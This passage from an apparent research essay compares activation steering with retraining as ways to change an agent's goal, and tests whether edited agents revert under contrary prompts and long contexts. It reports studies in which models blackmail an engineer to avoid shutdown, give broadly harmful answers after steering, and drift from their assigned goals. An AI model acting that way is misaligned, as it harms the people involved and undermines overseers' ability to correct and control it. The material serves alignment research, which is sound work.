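Comparing the edited agent with the unedited agent with moved cheese is most useful in mazes where the latter behaves differently from the retrained agents. For example, the new target could be in a part of the maze where the unedited mouse usually ignores cheese. A mouse retrained to reach that spot should go there anyway. Suppose the held-out mazes above were all of this kind, and the edited agent's distance was 0.10 from the unedited agent with moved cheese and 0.31 from the retrained agents. The edit would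 then look much more like a false belief about where the cheese is than a new goal.

### Steered and fine-tuned game players

Direct comparisons like this seem rare for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) came close to making one in *Policy Gradient Steering*. One of their agents had learned to cross a tiny grid to a goal by either of two equally long routes, one along the top and one along the bottom. It took the top route 43% of the time, and they wanted it to do so more often.

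They fine-tuned the agent with three updates to its weights. They also built a steering vector from the same kind of reward, by working out how a small change in the activations would make each rewarded action more likely:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)\big]$$

Here *G* is the reward that followed action *a*, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward, *o* is what the agent observed, and the gradient is with respect to the activations *h*. The steered agent took the top route 82% of the time and the fine-tuned agent 86%, and their paths were similar in length.

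The usual kind of steering vector is the average activations from top-route runs minus those from bottom-route runs. Steering with it left the figure at 41%. This agent has no memory, so its activations at the starting square are the same whichever way it is about to go. The two sets of activations differ only after the choice, so the vector represents where the agent ended up rather than what made it go there. An experimenter who had tried only this vector might have concluded that steering can't do what retraining does.

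The steered and fine-tuned agents have very similar route percentages, but the probabilities at individual squares show a side effect of steering. In the top-right corner, where a step down reaches the goal, the original agent took that step with probability 0.93. With steering, this fell to 0.75, averaged over five versions of the vector, while the probability of moving up against the edge rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The agent can try again after hitting the edge, so this hardly affects which route it completes. Measuring the distance between the steered and fine-tuned policies would detect the change, unless the fine-tuned agents behave the same way in that corner.

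Poupart and colleagues' main results don't include the distance between the edited and retrained agents. They report how far each method moved the agent from its original policy, which can't replace that measurement. In an experiment with simulated football, they tried to get a team that rarely passed to complete more passes, and scaled steering and fine-tuning to change the action probabilities by about the same amount. The steered team completed an average of 29.8 passes per match, while the fine-tuned team completed 4.8, slightly fewer than the original team's 6.0. The numbers varied a lot between matches, but two teams about equally far from the original evidently needn't be close to each other.

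The football result also shows that a fine-tuned agent isn't automatically a good reference. This one hadn't learned the rewarded behavior, so an edited agent's distance from it would have meant little. Steering and fine-tuning had more similar effects in chess, where each made a network about 1.5 times as likely, on average, to choose the right move in tactical puzzles. All three experiments changed how an agent played or which way it went, but none gave it a new target.

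### Steering and fine-tuning in language models

Xu and colleagues, whose formula for dose-response curves came up earlier, describe steering and fine-tuning as two ways of changing the same calculation. A layer multiplies its input *a* by weights *W* and adds a constant *b*, and an edit can change either:

$$a_{\text{next}} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,a + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Steering changes only the constant, so it adds the same amount for every input. Fine-tuning can also change *W*, which has an effect that depends on the input. Suppose one activation is 1 when a gem is in view and 0 otherwise. A weight change might turn this into a push of 3 towards the gem's door when there is a gem, and no push when there isn't. A steering vector that adds a constant push of 3 has the same effect in rooms with a gem, but also pushes the agent towards the door in rooms without one. An experimenter who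 tested only rooms with gems would find no difference.

On average scores, the two can come close. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B on a personality test and on a test of power-seeking that a language model graded from 0 to 4:

| Change to the model | Psychopathy test | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.87 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 100% | 3.50 |
| Steering vector trained with the same objective | 97% | 3.30 |
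| Steering vector from average differences | 53% | 2.95 |

On the personality test, how the researchers obtained the vector mattered more than whether they changed weights or activations. However, they fine-tuned only a small part of the network, and full fine-tuning could differ more from steering. Models with similar averages may also have answered individual questions differently.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) cites similar evidence from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where steering vectors trained with a reward for correct answers matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. It also cites evidence that this kind of training increases the likelihood of answers that the original model already gave sometimes. That might be why a single vector can perform about as well as full fine-tuning. If so, a target that a system has never pursued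 could be harder to install this way.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, compared steering and fine-tuning on a broader change in behaviour. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, averaged how this had changed each model's activations on 6,000 coding prompts, and added three times that average to the original model. The figures show how often each model gave a harmful and coherent answer on one safety benchmark:

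| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering produced broad misalignment without any change to the original model's weights. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the misalignment didn't come just from disturbing the model. But the vectors that caused it were taken from fine-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show that two independent methods arrive at the same result.

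The steered models also behaved differently from the fine-tuned ones. In Llama, fine-tuning didn't increase harmful answers on this benchmark, but a vector taken from the fine-tuned model increased them about ninefold. In a separate test of steering strengths on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the average change at its actual size produced harmful answers 0.3% of the time, while adding it at 2.5 times that size produced them 37% of the time. The average change seems to leave out part of what fine-tuning did, and scaling it up overshoots the effect of fine-tuning.

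The answers also differed in content. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often put unrequested code in its harmful answers, with an average score of 40 out of 100 for this, compared with 11 for the steered model. The steered model also gave harmful answers to some prompts that the fine-tuned model refused. For Qwen3.5-27B, the overall rates of 19.8% and 23.3% are fairly close, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison would have shown a worse match.

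### When retraining teaches the wrong goal

Retrained agents can learn the wrong goal too, as the CoinRun agent did. If every reference agent trained in mazes where the green key was in the left arm, they might all learn to go left, and would then behave much alike. An edited agent that also went left regardless of where the key was would match them, while one that pursued the key would look like a failure.

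Something similar can happen when developers train language models to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved in 22% of them on average. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas, collected answers in which the model behaved well, and trained it on those. The rate fell only to 15%. When the training answers also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%.

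By that measure the retraining worked, but training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in situations unlike its training far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. If someone used such a model as the reference for an edit meant to make a model ethical, an edit that only stopped blackmail in stories of this type could match the reference very well.

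Kutasov and colleagues got a better result with data less like the test, which trained the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas. The model did as well on the original test after about 3 million tokens of this data as after about 85 million tokens of the test-like data, and it did better in the audits. The researchers think it helped that the advice explained why some actions were better than others. Two retrained models can therefore score nearly the same on the test but behave differently elsewhere, which is a good reason to train the reference agents on several kinds of data.

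The retrained agent's goal depends on its earlier training as well as the new objective. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on different documents about how a model should behave.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internals, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. But some retraining carries over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

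Retrained agents are therefore a usable standard only after they have passed the same tests given to the edited agent, with obstacles, new settings and real trade-offs. The experimenter should set the pass mark before looking at the edited agent's results. Otherwise it would be easy to keep whichever retrained agents happen to resemble the edited one.

### Matches and mismatches

If the edited agent behaves differently from good reference agents, the edit may have failed to change the goal, or retraining may have changed something besides the goal. Retrained agents practice reaching the new target, so they may know better routes. Comparing where the agents end up, as well as each move they make, would help tell these explanations apart. If the edited agent reaches the same places by longer routes, the difference is probably in skill. If it goes off course mainly when the old target is nearby,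 the old goal probably still influences it.

A close match over many held-out states is good evidence that the edited agent will behave like a retrained one in similar states, but much weaker evidence about how either agent works inside. Poupart and colleagues warn that a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the vector means. In the maze network, an edit could send the mouse to a marked spot by creating a false cheese signal, while retraining could make the network ignore cheese and respond to the spot directly. Both mice might still take the same path through every test maze.

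To look for such a difference, the experimenter can make the same further change to the edited mouse and the retrained mice, such as disabling the later parts of the network that respond to the cheese signal. If the edited mouse then stops going to the spot but the retrained mice still go there, the edited mouse depends on its old way of finding cheese. This dependence is expected, since retargeting is supposed to reuse old skills. But it means that anything that interferes with the cheese signal, such as a second piece of real cheese, could send the edited mouse to the wrong place without affecting the retrained ones.

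## Whether the old goal returns under contrary prompts and in long contexts

An edited agent may match the retrained ones for a while and then return to its old goal. This counts as reversion only if the edit is still in place. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues stopped editing their Sokoban agent, it switched to a shorter path. That wasn't reversion, because the edit was no longer keeping it on the longer one.

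The old goal may return for at least three reasons. First, the edit may fade, or something else may outweigh it. A stronger edit should then delay the return, and a context with many examples of the old goal being pursued may be enough to cause it, even without any arguments. Second, the system may correct itself, which can happen without anything in the context opposing the edit. Third, arguments in the context may persuade the system to give up its new goal. The return should then depend on the content of the arguments, and the same arguments should work on an unedited agent that has the new goal.

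### Restarts while the steering stays on

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of self-correction. The researchers asked five Llama and Gemma models everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated subject. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. The researchers added one feature's direction at every token the model wrote, at a strength chosen to lower the average first-attempt score to 30 out of 100. A second model graded the answers and counted a new attempt only if the steered model explicitly started over.

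Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. Each of the other four models improved in this way in less than 1% of answers. In one case, Llama was answering a question about probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well, apart from a reference to a law of optics.

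Without steering, the models never started over in 7,892 answers, so the restarts were a response to the steering. The researchers also found 26 features that respond differently to answers that fit the question than to answers that don't. Switching these off cut the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5% and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Switching off random features that were active about as often and as strongly did not lower the share, which was 7.9%.

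Because the researchers had used the same questions to find the 26 features and to test them, they repeated the test on 20 new questions. The model corrected itself successfully in 5.0% of answers (12) with the features on and in 3.8% (9) with all 26 off, a difference so small that the second test adds little. Oddly, about half of the features are more active when the answer is on topic, so they don't seem to simply detect when the model goes off topic.

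The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart, since reading off-topic text in its answer is evidently enough. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of its corrections improved the answer. The steering therefore makes the model worse at both restarting and recovering.

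It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a correction. The researchers compared what the steered model wrote after a correction with what it wrote after an on-topic passage of the same length. The average score was 54.5 after a correction, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 8.7 with no passage. They conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. But they took the corrections from episodes of successful resistance, which they define as cases where the answer improved, and did not select the other passages for quality. That difference alone could account for some of the gap.

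The steering pushed these models towards a subject but gave them no new goal, and the question they were supposed to answer stayed in the prompt. An agent that had acquired a new goal would have less reason to treat its actions as mistakes, unless the prompt still stated the old goal. In that case, even a low rate of self-correction could matter over a long run. If an agent had a 3.8% chance of reverting at each step, independent of the other steps, it would have a 69% chance of reverting at least once in 30 steps. Real steps aren't independent, but a test with one short answer still can't show that an edit will last.

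### A dose against examples in the context

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how much context it takes to outweigh an edit. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would make certain statements, some of which suited a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Before each question, they showed the model up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona at various strengths.

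Their idea is that both methods change the same thing, the model's belief about which persona is answering. Steering changes how plausible the persona is before the model has seen any examples, and each example then counts as evidence. In slightly different notation from theirs,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{no persona})} = km + b + \gamma N^{q}$$

Here *m* is the dose, *N* is the number of examples, and *b* is the model's starting preference. *k* and γ set how strongly the dose and the examples count, and *q* is below 1 because each further example adds less than the last.

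For an edit towards a new goal and a context full of the old one, the examples count against the edit, so the last term becomes negative. The two goals are equally likely when the terms cancel, which happens at

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{km + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/q}$$

Suppose that *k* = 3, *b* = −2, γ = 1 and *q* = ½ (invented values). With no edit and no examples, the log-odds of choosing the new goal are −2, so the model chooses it 12% of the time.

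| Dose | Log-odds of the new goal, no examples | Chooses the new goal, no examples | Contrary examples that cancel the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 99.9% | 49 |

At a dose of 2, the model still chooses the new goal 88% of the time after four contrary examples. That rate falls to 50% after 16 examples and to 12%, its level before the edit, after 36. A test that used only short contexts would show almost none of this decline. Doses of 2 and 3 also produce nearly the same results without contrary examples, although it takes three times as many examples to cancel the larger dose.

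The formula's predictions for doses left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's actual answers, and Bigelow and colleagues found much the same in Llama-3.1-70B. In some experiments that set steering against the examples in the prompt, steering away from a persona increased the number of examples the model needed before adopting it. But they fitted the formula to averages over many contexts, so it may predict a single conversation much less well. It also breaks down at high doses, where the answers approach 50% however many examples there are, so raising the dose is only a limited defence against reversion.

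### Edits in long conversations

A steering vector doesn't weaken as the context grows, because the researcher adds it again at every token. Its effect seems to depend on the vector staying present for most of the forward pass. Shih and colleagues added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place any other changes it had caused. In all 14 cases, this removed the effect unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

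Steering's influence on the text can still weaken as a conversation grows. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers at every token. Over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, the method scored 0.65 points lower than when the researchers made the same requests separately. By the tenth turn it scored 0.75, compared with 0.16 without steering. A version trained with earlier conversation turns in its context stayed above 1.3 throughout. Much of the loss therefore probably came from a lack of training on long contexts.

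A score can fall without the old behaviour returning. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that were both fluent and about the intended concept over 20 turns. With the best steering method, this combined share fell from 93% to 80% while the share about the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the model had become less fluent without reverting. With the usual vector of average differences, the combined share fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt, it fell from 91% to 71%. Experimenters should therefore count returns to the old target separately from replies with no target.

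Models sometimes drift away from their usual assistant character over long conversations, and an edit can also limit this drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks the drift along a direction in the activations and describes an edit that limits how far the activations can move. When the researchers replayed several troubling conversations with the same user messages and the edit applied, the model kept its assistant character and behaved less harmfully. These were individual case studies, and the edit preserved a character the model already had, so it could be harder to keep a model to a goal it never had.

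### Goal drift without an edit

Over time, agents also tend to move away from goals set by ordinary instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this tendency as goal drift. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The agents then received news items and stakeholder messages encouraging them to pursue the other goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

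When the prompt merely stated the goal, the four models tested, all now old, had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 for a profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for an emissions goal. Firmer instructions reduced these scores significantly. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a time and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no misaligned investments in 240 runs. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones, so a test that counts only new actions can miss some drift.

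The contents of the context mattered more than its length. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, most drift scores were much lower. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. That would fit Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which depends on the number of examples.

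More recent models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when a model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift across the portfolio experiments. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

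One of their experiments closely resembles an edit. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions and left the rest of the context unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. If an edited agent keeps pursuing its old goal in a context like this, the edit may still be no weaker than a plain instruction.

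Agents can also drift more readily toward some values than others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then added comments to the code that argued for the other value. When the rule put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini broke it more often as the tasks went on, and by the ninth of 12 tasks it did so in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security.

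*ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models in long coding sessions and reports that shortening the earlier context to save space (compaction) didn't reliably restore the models' usual character after it drifted, but a single reminder largely did. Reminding an edited agent of its original task could therefore strongly pressure it to return to the old goal, even without any argument.

### A masked goal or a persuadable agent

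If an edited agent returns to its old goal, the edit may have hidden that goal without removing it. This is plausible for steering, which doesn't change the weights. Brown and Young's maze agents kept old preferences even after further training on a new object. If the old goal did persist, contrary prompts reveal it.

But unedited agents also drift, which shows that an agent can abandon a goal without having a hidden one. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a preference from training would just be a different value of *b*, and enough examples would cancel it too, because the formula has no term for whether a preference is genuine. However, the formula covers yes-or-no answers about personas, and an argument may not work like a list of examples.

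Saebo and colleagues found that the agents responded to arguments, but much more readily to arguments for values they probably already held from training. An edited agent's old goal could have the same advantage.

Arguing for a third goal would help to show whether the old goal survived an edit or the agent is merely easy to persuade. Suppose an edit makes an agent pursue a gem instead of a coin, and the context then argues for a key. An agent that is merely easy to persuade should pursue the key. If it returns to the coin, which the context doesn't mention, the old goal was probably still there and the argument only weakened the edit.

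The experimenter should also test arguments and information separately, because an agent that had only mistaken the gem for a coin would leave the gem as soon as it learned from the context that the gem was not a coin.

How easily a goal is overridden also depends on how the network receives it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained a language model with a separate channel for control signals, which the text can't alter. The model kept following those signals under adversarial prompts that defeated both prompting and activation steering in comparable models. That makes the control more robust, but it doesn't show that the model's goal is stronger.

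### The same pressure on an unedited agent

Testers can judge whether a return to the old goal counts against the edit by applying the same contrary prompts and long contexts to an unedited agent that was given the new goal through training or instruction. If only the edited agent loses the new goal, the edit was less effective than the training or instruction. If both agents lose it equally, the reversion is no special evidence against the edit.

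Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared system prompts, steering and training as ways to give three small models each of 11 personas. They added instructions to abandon any assumed character, and a classifier judged whether the persona was still recognizable. Prompted personas often disappeared. Steered ones lasted much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained ones lasted best on average.

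The trained models were also tested on continuing a conversation in which the original model had written the first reply. After the full training, the classifier scored their personas between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. After only the first stage of training, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84, because the models returned to the ordinary assistant's manner more often. Anyone using trained agents as a reference therefore has to report how thoroughly they were trained.

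*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) reports that steering Gemma-2-27B with a single direction gave it most of the resistance to persona-based pressure that moral training had produced, though steering helped least when the pressure used fiction. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), steering vectors withstood requests to suppress a concept better than prompts did.

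None of these studies gave a model a new goal and then watched for the old one over a long task. A test that did could work like this:

1. Prepare an edited agent, an instructed agent and a trained agent with the same new target.
2. Adjust them until they prefer the new target equally strongly when there is no pressure.
3. Give all three the same prepared contexts: neutral text, examples of the old pursuit, arguments for the old target and arguments for a third one, all of the same length.
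4. Record which target each agent pursues, or whether it pursues none.

Step 2 should use log-odds where possible, because agents at 98% and 99.9% can differ greatly in how much pressure they withstand. Matching also keeps a weak edit from looking robust just because it has little effect to lose. The contexts have to be prepared in advance, because an agent that drifts early would otherwise fill its own context with text that encourages more drift.

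These results are invented:

| Agent | No pressure: new target | Arguments for the old target: new target | Arguments for a third target: new / old / third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 90% | 41% | 55% / 38% / 7% |
| Instructed | 90% | 44% | 56% / 6% / 38% |
| Trained | 90% | 71% | 80% / 3% / 17% |

Under arguments for the old target, the edited agent keeps the new target about as well as the instructed one, so its reversion there isn't a weakness specific to the edit. In the last column, when the arguments favour a third target and the agents give up the new one, the instructed agent mostly adopts the third target but the edited agent mostly returns to the old one, which is good evidence that the edit had only masked the old goal.

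An agent trained from scratch is a better reference than one trained from the original agent's weights, which could revert to the old goal for the same reason as the edited agent. Training from scratch is rarely possible with a large language model, so the instructed agent may have to be the main comparison.

The test also needs enough runs. Most of Menon and colleagues' portfolio experiments used ten runs per model. If one agent kept the new target in nine of ten runs and another in five, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time.
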